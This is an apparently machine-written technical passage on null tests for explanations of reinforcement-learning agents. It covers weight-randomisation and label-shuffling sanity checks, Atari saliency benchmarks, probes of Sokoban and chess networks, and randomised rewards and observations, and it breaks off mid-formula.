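# Null and sanity-check tests for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

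## What a null test of an explanation checks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Its policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell how the network works by reading its numerical weights directly. Researchers have therefore built many methods for explaining what a trained agent does. A null test checks such an explanation by applying the same method to a control system that lacks the relevant learning, such as a copy of the network with random weights, and comparing the two results. If they are alike, the original explanation is not evidence of anything the agent learned.

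One common explanation is the saliency map, which gives each pixel of the agent's input a score for how much it mattered to the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, computed such maps for agents that play Atari video games. One of the games was Pong, a simple table tennis in which the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball to a built-in opponent. To score one spot in a frame, they blurred the picture around that spot, ran the network on the blurred frame and measured how far its output moved. Write π_u(I) for the numbers that the network produces from frame I just before it converts them into action probabilities, and I′ for the frame with a blur around pixel (i, j). The score is then

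S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Once the agent had played a winning shot, the map centred entirely on the ball.

A map can highlight the ball even if the agent hasn't learned to follow it. Most of a Pong frame is plain background, which blurring doesn't change, so the score there is close to zero for any network, trained or not. Only the ball, the paddles and the few other marks on the screen can be highlighted. To tell whether the map reflects learning, one needs to compare it with a map of the same frame, made by the same method, from a network that never learned to play.

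Researchers have often drawn the conclusion without making the comparison. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveys 90 papers and finds 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Only three of those claims came with further or more direct experimental evidence. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports maps for Pong agents that highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible grounds for a decision. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, which kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The agents had come to depend on that paddle, which follows the ball so closely that the two vertical positions correlate above 99%. These maps may well have depended on what the agents had learned. They misled because they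 did not show how the agents used each object, a separate problem that a null test does not check for.

Researchers were running analyses on things that cannot contain the effect before they applied the idea to neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper collects similar results from AI, where several families of methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the easy cases. In the harder cases, the effect is well above chance but typical of a random network, so only a comparison with a random network reveals the problem.

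### The agent and its environment

Five ingredients define the environment in which an agent acts:

- S, the set of states. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. In a video game it includes the position and speed of every object.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(s′|s, a), the dynamics: the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
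- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- O(o|s), the observation function: the probability that the agent receives observation o when the state is s.

At each step, the environment is in a state s, and the agent receives an observation o drawn from O(o|s). The policy, π(a|o), assigns a probability to each action, and the agent takes one. The agent then receives the reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state according to T. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the expected return.

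Many accounts leave O out and let the agent observe the state itself, a setting known as a Markov decision process. When the agent receives only partial information about the state, the setting is usually called a partially observable Markov decision process (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The distinction matters for explanations because a saliency map scores parts of o, while people's questions are generally about s. Atrey and colleagues point out that a game renders its hidden state into pixels, and that the blurs and masks behind most saliency maps alter those pixels in ways that no state of the game would produce. A single frame also leaves out part of the state. In Pong, for example, it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Designers therefore commonly feed the network several frames at once or give it a memory of earlier ones, so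 π depends on recent observations as well as the current one.

### Kinds of explanation

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts their methods by what they explain: a single action, a particular sequence of events, or the whole policy. These methods produce quite different claims about the agent, and a null test of a method has to test the claim it produces.

A saliency map concerns a single action. Some methods for making one, like that of Greydanus and colleagues, alter part of the input and record the effect. Others compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in each pixel. In both cases the claim is that the policy's output at that moment depended more on the highlighted parts of the observation than on the rest.

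Shapley values are used to make a similar claim and have a stricter definition. They come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players. In a parliament of 100 seats where two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2, any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite their different sizes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats the features of the agent's state as the players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in some output when that feature becomes known, across every order in which the features could become known. The output may be the probability of an action, the return the agent goes on to collect, or a prediction of that return. Beechey and colleagues found that earlier work was often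 unclear about which of these its Shapley values explained.

A policy summary is a selection of episodes or moments offered as representative of how the agent behaves. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used HIGHLIGHTS to pick out the most important states in an agent's play, and added a reward decomposition for each one. The decomposition splits Q(s, a), the return that the agent expects after taking action a in state s, into one part for each source of reward. For a driving agent, the parts might be progress along the road and the penalty for a collision. The claim here is that the agent prefers an action because of the reward it expects from a particular source.

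Surrogate models replace the network with something a person can read. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the actions the trained network chooses in many situations. Anyone who offers the tree as an explanation claims that its branching rules describe the policy. Agreement on actions doesn't establish this, because two different rules can choose the same action in all of those situations.

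To probe a network, the tester records the activations of its hidden units and trains a small classifier to predict some fact from them, such as the position of the ball. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes also recover information with high accuracy from random networks, and that they detect what a network encodes but does not necessarily use. In a demonstration on 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe trained on a language model with entirely random weights predicted better than chance whether a sentence was favourable.

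### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that later work on null tests of explanations largely builds on. They studied image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture and return a score for each possible label.

The weight-randomisation test replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the saliency map for the same image. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers in a cascade, starting with the one nearest the output and randomising one more at each step until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. A map meant to help someone debug a model should change, because the weights hold everything the model has learned.

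In the data-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training set, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network of the same design on the result. They required the network to reproduce the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training pictures. A large network can do this by memorising, though it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The requirement distinguishes the control from an untrained network, because the control has fitted its data and lacks only the real relation between pictures and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same under that change cannot have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

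"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network for recognising objects in ImageNet photographs, and on two smaller kinds of network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). It ran the label test only on the smaller networks. It compared maps using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by score, one using signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns in two images, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. The paper also compared real maps with random noise and found values very near zero, so a high value indicates that two maps are alike.

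Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative contributions on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps, and those from combining it with Grad-CAM, did not change however much of the network was random. For a network that estimates children's age from bone X-rays, the guided-backpropagation maps from trained and random weights were almost indistinguishable. With shuffled labels, the guided-backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, which would look plausible to a casual viewer.

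For two other methods, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image before a similar multiplication. The rank correlation between original and randomised maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were kept, but stayed high when absolute values were used. A viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Someone who looks at such maps in a single colour that doesn't distinguish positive from negative scores would miss the change.

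Researchers have since applied both tests to other systems, including object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the 2018 results by showing that the outcome of weight randomisation depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on images made up of several objects, only one of which determined the label. This suggests that some of the original failures were partly due to images with a single prominent object, where a trained and a random network have little else to highlight. The calibration against noise is also lenient, since maps from two random networks of the same design may resemble each other far more than they resemble noise. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, draws five sets of random weights and uses the similarity among their explanations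 as a baseline. The trained model's explanation was always further from the random ones than they were from each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a method to count as an explanation.

### Why an edge detector can resemble an explanation

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found some of them strikingly similar, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. People also expect a bird classifier to look at a bird's outline, so they can mistake a picture of that outline for an explanation of the model's decision.

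Part of the likeness comes from the structure of the networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the picture, and each position yields a unit that is active if the result is positive and zero otherwise. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with one such layer, a 3-by-3 filter and a sum over all positions at the end. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

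Σₖ Σₗ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1,

where w(k, l) are the nine filter weights and a is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In a uniform region all nine units are in the same condition, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge some are active and others are not, and the gradient changes. Nothing in this depends on what the weights are, so a random filter will trace edges as well. Adebayo and colleagues put forward only as a possibility that the same thing happens in networks with many layers.

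Multiplying by the input has a similar effect for a simpler reason. An MNIST digit is white on black, and black pixels have the value zero, so their product with any gradient is also zero. The digit therefore shows up in the product even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random vectors and found that the input's structure dominated the result, especially for sparse images like MNIST digits. Pong frames are similarly sparse, with a few sharp shapes on a flat background.

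### Labels, data and delay

Weight randomisation can be applied to agents with little change, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied it to four of them. Label shuffling does not carry over because reinforcement learning has no labels. The environment returns a reward for the action the agent took, without indicating which action was right. Some algorithms do compute a target for the network to match. In Q-learning it is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. But the agent estimates that value itself, and the estimate changes during training.

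A tester could instead randomise the rewards. If rewards no longer depended on state or action, every policy would have the same expected return in episodes of fixed length, so training could not improve it. Adebayo and colleagues required their classifiers to fit their training data, but the tester could not require this of the control agent, because it would have no fixed set of examples to memorise.

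Another obstacle is that a control agent may learn from different observations than the original agent, because an agent's actions determine which states it reaches. A classifier with shuffled labels, by contrast, trains on the same pictures as the original. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, strong agents learn to tunnel through to the far side. A control agent that plays badly will seldom train on a frame with a finished tunnel, and that alone could cause a difference between the two agents' maps of such a frame. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this online setting from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier experience. In the offline setting, a tester could shuffle the rewards in the record without changing the observations, though this would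 still change the task the agent learns.

Finally, the reason for an action may lie many steps ahead. In the Atari game Skiing, as Delfosse and colleagues describe it, the agent loses between 3 and 7 points at each step for the time elapsed, and receives the large reward for passing correctly between pairs of flags only at the end of the run. Their standard deep agents did worse on it than random play. With a classifier, the label that explains the output belongs to the picture being examined, so a tester can swap it for another picture's label. A turn halfway down the slope in Skiing is explained by its effect on a later reward, so no single frame has a label to swap. A tester can instead break the link between the state and what the agent sees of it, by altering O so that observations carry no information about the state while leaving T and R unchanged.

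## Randomising the weights of a trained agent

Weight randomisation is the natural first check on an explanation of an agent because it needs no retraining. The trained network and every randomised copy receive the same recorded observations, so the comparison is not affected by different agents reaching different states.

### The procedure

1. Record a set of states from the trained agent's play and keep it fixed.
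2. For each state, pick the output to explain, usually the action the trained agent prefers, and compute the explanation e.
3. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the explanation of the same output again.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well and recompute. Continue until no learned weights remain.
5. At each stage, measure the similarity ρ(e, êₗ), where êₗ is the explanation after randomising every layer from the output down to layer l. Average it over the states and plot it against the number of randomised layers.

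If the explanation depends on the weights, the curve falls towards the value for unrelated explanations. If the curve stays high at first and drops later, the explanation depends on the lower layers but hardly at all on the upper ones. The tester has to explain the same action's output throughout, because a random network often selects a different action, and the maps for two actions can differ even within one network.

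The test takes little computing time by the standards of reinforcement learning. A typical network for Atari games has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, so each state needs six maps, one from the trained network and one for each layer randomised. A thousand states from each of four games require 24,000 maps per method, which take 20 hours to compute at three seconds a map.

### Four Atari agents

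Huber, Limmer and André followed this procedure in their 2022 journal article *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained deep Q-networks, which estimate a value q(I, a) for every action a from an input I and take the action with the highest estimate. The input is the last four frames of the game, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The chosen games were Breakout and Space Invaders, which such networks play very well, and Frostbite and Pac-Man, which they play badly. The test used 1,000 states from each game.

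All five saliency methods in the comparison alter the input and record what happens to the output:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a patch of one colour across the frame. The score is the resulting fall in the value of the action under study, q(I) − q(I′).
- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method that Greydanus and colleagues used on Pong. It adds up the squared changes in the values of all the actions.
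- RISE multiplies the frame by many random masks and scores a pixel by the average value the agent gives when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the frame into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels, and deletes different combinations of them. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the agent's output from the patches that remain.
- SARFA converts the values into probabilities and combines two quantities. Δp is the fall in the probability of the chosen action, and K is close to 1 when the other actions keep their relative probabilities. The score, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), is high only if altering the region affects the chosen action specifically.

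Huber and colleagues compared maps by Spearman rank correlation, structural similarity and the correlation of edge directions. If randomising the weights only turns a map into its negative, the map still highlights the same shapes, but a correlation would indicate a complete change. They therefore measured similarity with and without multiplying each randomised map by −1, and kept the higher value. To establish how similar unrelated maps are, they compared 100 pairs of random maps and found mean similarities below 0.04 on every measure.

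Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in the original tests on image classifiers. LIME was an exception only in its edge directions, which remained highly correlated with those in the original maps after randomisation, while the other two measures fell. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels, which are the same for a given frame whatever the network's weights. Their borders produce the same hard edges in every map of that frame, even when the scores inside them change. A tester who relied only on edge directions would probably have rejected LIME for the wrong reason.

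Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, because randomising the output layer had little effect on its maps. That layer turns the network's internal features into action values, so a map that barely depends on it is little help in explaining why the agent chose one action over another.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let h be the activations of the last hidden layer and Δh their change when part of the frame is blurred. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights W, so Noise Sensitivity computes ½‖WΔh‖². If W contains independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected score for m actions is

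½ m σ² ‖Δh‖².

On average, then, the map with a random output layer shows how strongly each region disturbs the hidden layer. A trained output layer also tends to give large scores where this disturbance is large, so the two maps can look alike even though the randomised network no longer has the learned policy.

Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Keeping the blur but scoring only the action under study, with the formula from Occlusion Sensitivity, greatly increased the dependence on the output layer. They think the original formula picks up a general disturbance across all the outputs. But the new formula also keeps the sign of the change, which the original removes by squaring, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Either way, the fix is simple,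 and anyone using the original formula to explain a particular choice has reason to adopt it.

### Choosing an action and valuing a state

A method can pass the weight test and still rank the pixels badly, so Huber and colleagues added an insertion metric. It starts from a fully covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map scores highest. If the map ranks the pixels well, the agent's output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve.

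A Q-network's outputs reflect both the value of the state and the differences between actions, so a test can measure either. If three actions have values of 49, 50 and 51, nearly all of each number reflects how good the state is, and only the small differences determine the choice. Huber and colleagues measured the two separately. For the value of the state, they used q(I, a) divided by its value on the original frame. For the choice of action, they used the advantage, which is q(I, a) minus the average over all actions (−1, 0 and 1 in the example).

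The table gives the mean areas when the covered pixels are black. The last column is a baseline in which random numbers replace the saliency map.

| Game | Output measured | Occlusion Sensitivity | SARFA | Noise Sensitivity | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | State value | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man | Advantage | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | State value | 3.16 | 1.97 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
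| Breakout | Advantage | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | State value | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | State value | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Of the methods in the table, Occlusion Sensitivity is best for state value and SARFA is best for advantage in all four games. LIME, which is not in the table, did better than both in Breakout, with 7.48 for state value and 0.71 for advantage, and slightly better than Occlusion Sensitivity on state value in Space Invaders. The Pac-Man maps illustrate the difference between state value and advantage. The other methods often highlighted the on-screen score, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did. The score is a good guide to how well the game is going, but the player doesn't need it to decide where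 to move.

These rankings depend heavily on how the metric covers pixels. When it used random pixels instead of black ones, the random maps beat every method on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Under random covering, Occlusion Sensitivity with a black patch scored 0.54 for state value in Pac-Man, below the random map's 0.85. Switching to a grey patch raised that score to 2.98 but lowered the score under black covering from 3.08 to 0.32. A map of this kind shows only which pixels matter when they are replaced in a particular way.

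There are other reasons to be cautious about these scores. The researchers tuned each method's settings on the insertion metric itself, trying 4,918 combinations. This makes the comparison between methods fairer but inflates the absolute scores. The results vary widely between states. For Occlusion Sensitivity on state value in Pac-Man, the standard deviation is 3.2, which is larger than the mean. The agents also sometimes gave a fully covered frame a higher value than the original. Such frames never appeared in training, so the network's values for them may have little to do with how it plays.

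### What survives randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. Guided backpropagation does badly on the test when the upper layers of an image classifier are randomised. But when they blurred the regions that each method scored highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the regions chosen by guided backpropagation mattered more to the classifier than those chosen by plain gradients. They attribute this conflict to the test's similarity measure and the order in which it randomises the layers.

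The structural similarity of two image patches A and B is the product of two factors. One compares their average brightness. The other is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unless the patches are negatively related, this factor is smallest when the covariance is zero. Two patches of unrelated noise meet that condition, so a method that returned fresh noise each time would get an almost perfect result without using the network at all. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in the test that has nothing to do with how well they explain the model.

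RISE draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same network will differ somewhat unless the tester reuses the masks. Running a method twice on the trained agent shows how similar its explanations are when the weights have not changed. Lower similarity after randomisation is evidence that the explanations depend on the weights only if it is well below that level.

The order in which layers are randomised matters because the lower part of the network still works as before. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the part that keeps its learned weights and g is the random part above it. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a correct explanation will score that pixel zero before and after randomisation. Some similarity between the two sets of scores is therefore a sign that the explanation is accurate.

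Strong activations in φ also tend to remain influential when the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of activations feeding one unit through random weights, with every activation in the first group at least K times as large as any in the second. If the groups are equal in size, K = 10 and the first group's total contribution is positive, their result gives a probability of only about 3% that the second group's contribution matches or exceeds it. For this reason, a map of a sparse Atari frame may keep highlighting the few objects after the upper layers have been randomised.

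Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, a classifier with such connections, its scores for the 1,000 labels remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The network's behaviour had hardly changed, so an accurate explanation should have stayed nearly the same too.

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, but can't show which of two passing methods is better. Most of the Atari results still hold, since they show that the maps do change. However, the method with the lowest curve can't be assumed to be the most faithful.

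### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) offers two versions of the test that address these objections.

The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces the noise in explanations before comparing them. It adds slight noise to the input 50 times, averages the 50 explanations, and does the same for the randomised network. It also randomises from the input layer upwards, so that the lower layers don't keep their original features. On ImageNet classifiers, the similarity scores of gradient methods rose strongly after averaging, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains just a small part of the difference. Computing 50 explanations instead of one would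 also increase the Atari example's 20 hours to 1,000.

The second, Efficient MPRT, does without similarity measures. It sorts the scores of an explanation into bins and calculates their entropy,

ξ(e) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative increase after randomising the whole network, (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e). A faithful explanation should become more complex, because the random network's outputs are more disordered. The order of the layers no longer matters, and each state needs only two explanations.

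Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 result. Random maps ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, though a few real methods still ranked below them in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently each test behaved under small and large disturbances to the input or the network. At least one revised version beat the original in all 16 combinations of data, network and methods, though often by less than the margin of error. The best score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

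The entropy depends on how the scores are distributed but not on where they are, and this weakness matters for agents. If randomisation moved the highlight from the ball to an empty corner and left the scores otherwise the same, the test would show no change. Hedström and colleagues ran both versions on image classifiers only, and they warn that the entropy version may vary with the size of the objects in the picture. For an agent, it makes sense to report both the similarity after randomising the whole network and the curve by layer. The whole-network similarity avoids the problem of surviving features, and the curve can still locate a fault like the one in Noise Sensitivity.

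### Probes and untrained networks

Probes need a different version of the test, because a probe fitted to the trained network will naturally fail on a randomised one. Since probes can also succeed on random networks, the tester has to train a new probe on the randomised network and compare its accuracy with the original probe's accuracy on the trained network.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model for predicting the effects of its moves. Its network has three recurrent layers, which keep a memory of earlier steps, and runs through them three times before each move.

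For every square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". The smaller probes took only the 32 activations at the square itself as input and had 160 parameters, too few to compute much on their own. The larger ones took the activations from a 3-by-3 block of squares and had 1,440 parameters. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

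The baseline probes took the raw observation as input, which describes each square with seven numbers. Probes on the agent's activations did far better. Expanding the input from one square to a 3-by-3 block improved the baseline probes considerably but the activation probes very little, which suggests that the agent already stores the relevant information at each square.

Comparison with a probe on one square of the raw observation rules out the possibility that the agent's probe uses only what is visible at that square. It doesn't show how much the agent learned, because each layer combines neighbouring squares, and after several passes the activations at one square can reflect a large part of the board even if the weights are random. A probe on an untrained network would have access to that wider view, so it is the stricter baseline.

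Bush and colleagues ran a similar test using copies of the agent saved during training. They saved a copy every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, and trained new probes on each copy. The probes improved mostly early in training. Over the same period, the agent began to solve extra levels when it had to stand still for five steps before moving, as one would expect if it used the time to plan. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the improvement.

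Changes in the agent's behaviour might affect the probes' scores, though, because the probes predict the agent's own moves, and these may be harder to predict early in training. A poor early score could therefore mean that the network holds no plan, or only that the agent's future moves are erratic. A tester can remove this ambiguity by running the trained agent's episodes through an untrained network and training a new probe on that network to predict the trained agent's moves. Both probes are then tested on the same boards, with the same correct answers.

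Bush and colleagues also used a random baseline when they changed the agent's plans. They added a direction found by a trained probe to the activations to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. This worked in 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 27.8% to 33.7% for directions from untrained probes scaled to a similar size. For pushing a box along a longer route, the success rates were 56.2% to 80.6% with trained probes and 4.1% to 31.5% with untrained ones. This control uses a random probe in a trained agent, so it shows that the particular direction matters but does not test what a probe could find in an untrained agent.

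*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a 135-parameter probe that replaces the final layer of a similar Sokoban agent, which has 0.8 million parameters, and predicts the agent's next action with 77.9% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline from an untrained network, where a probe might score well above the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common moves. The stronger evidence is that the trained network, with the probe choosing its moves, could handle grids two to three times larger in area than those it was trained on.

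In chess, the choice of positions can affect the baseline. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports correlational and causal evidence that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network, takes future moves into account in tactically complex positions. The study selected unusually complex positions, where looking ahead is most likely to be necessary. An untrained network would have to be tested on the same positions, since their later moves may be easier or harder to guess than those in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues the work on a version of Leela with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that takes only the current board as input. This makes it simpler to construct an altered board and transfer activations between it and the original.

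### A random network is not a trained policy

Once its weights are random, a Q-network's outputs no longer estimate return, and its preferred actions have no connection with reward. Binder and colleagues similarly argue that randomising a classifier produces a model nobody would obtain by training on the data, so it is unclear what the comparison shows about a model in use. A difference between the explanations of the trained and randomised agents shows that the method responds to the weights, but not which effect of training it responds to.

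Training changes a network in many ways, including the size of its activations and the shapes its filters detect, and some of these changes could occur whether or not the agent learned to use what it sees. Suppose a saliency method highlights moving objects in any trained network and produces a blur for any untrained one. It would easily pass the weight test, but it would also give the same map for an agent that follows the ball and for one that has learned a fixed sequence of moves and ignores the screen.

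## Building an environment with corrupted observations

A data-randomisation test for an agent needs a control agent that trains on the same task but cannot learn the same things from its observations. A tester can build one by replacing the observation function O with a corrupted version, O′, and leaving the states, actions, dynamics T and rewards R unchanged. The control agent starts from the same kind of untrained network as the original and trains with the same algorithm for the same number of steps.

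Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into separate mechanisms, which makes it easy to see why O can change alone. For the first step of an episode, the probability is

p(s, o, a, s′) = p₀(s) · O(o|s) · π(a|o) · T(s′|s, a),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. The observation function appears in one factor only. An agent with corrupted observations will act differently and so reach different states, but the expected return of any given sequence of actions stays the same, because it depends only on p₀, T and R. A sequence of paddle movements that wins 30% of Pong games with the normal screen also wins 30% of them with a scrambled one.

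No published study appears to have run this whole test on an agent, from training under a corrupted O′ to comparing the control's explanations with the original's. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* randomised weights but did not retrain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that recent frameworks for evaluating explanations are mainly designed for static supervised learning and don't apply directly to agents' policies. Even in research on robustness, none of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected changed the observation function. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) plans to include an agent that cools a data centre using a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, but it has no results yet, and its benchmark will measure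 whether explanations help a programmer repair the agent. A tester therefore has to assemble the procedure from parts that researchers have tested separately, mostly on classifiers, and nobody has measured how reliable the combination is.

### Why not scramble the dynamics or the rewards?

Scrambling the dynamics would give the control agent a different task. If the ball in Pong moved differently for the control, the two agents' explanations could differ for that reason alone, and the tester could not tell this apart from the effect of learning.

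Randomising the rewards looks more promising, since it leaves the game and the screen intact. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) tried it in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* to study memorisation. They divided the state space into three bins and, with probability p, multiplied the reward in a bin by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers depended on the starting state but stayed the same whenever the agent returned to it. Agents that always began from one starting state learned the random rewards. With 100 starting states, agents could not memorise all the random rewards and learned what remained of the true ones, until none remained at p = 1.

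One of Zhang, Ballas and Pineau's tasks was Cartpole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and the episode ends when it fails. They point out that any policy that finds positive reward in Cartpole, even random reward, and learns to collect more of it will also do well on the original task. To collect more, the agent has to keep the episode going by balancing the pole. A control agent trained on random rewards could therefore learn to balance the pole, even though it was supposed to lack that skill.

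Random rewards have had larger effects on language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigned the rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

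The size of this gain is uncertain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced it on the same Qwen model but found that random rewards had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. It also argues that the Qwen model's accuracy before training was probably underestimated, which would make part of the gain an artefact of a low starting score.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the model, which it says can amplify habits the model already had. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training leads the model to retrieve memorised answers. Memorisation can't be the whole cause, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao,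 Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found gains on newly generated problems. In one experiment, they replaced the text of every training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

These models had learned a great deal before the random rewards began. Mao and colleagues found that early checkpoints of the model OLMo-2, from before it had learned much, hardly improved even with correct rewards. An Atari agent that starts from random weights resembles those early checkpoints more than it resembles Qwen, so large gains are less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe an analysis in which the rate of learning is proportional to

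J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

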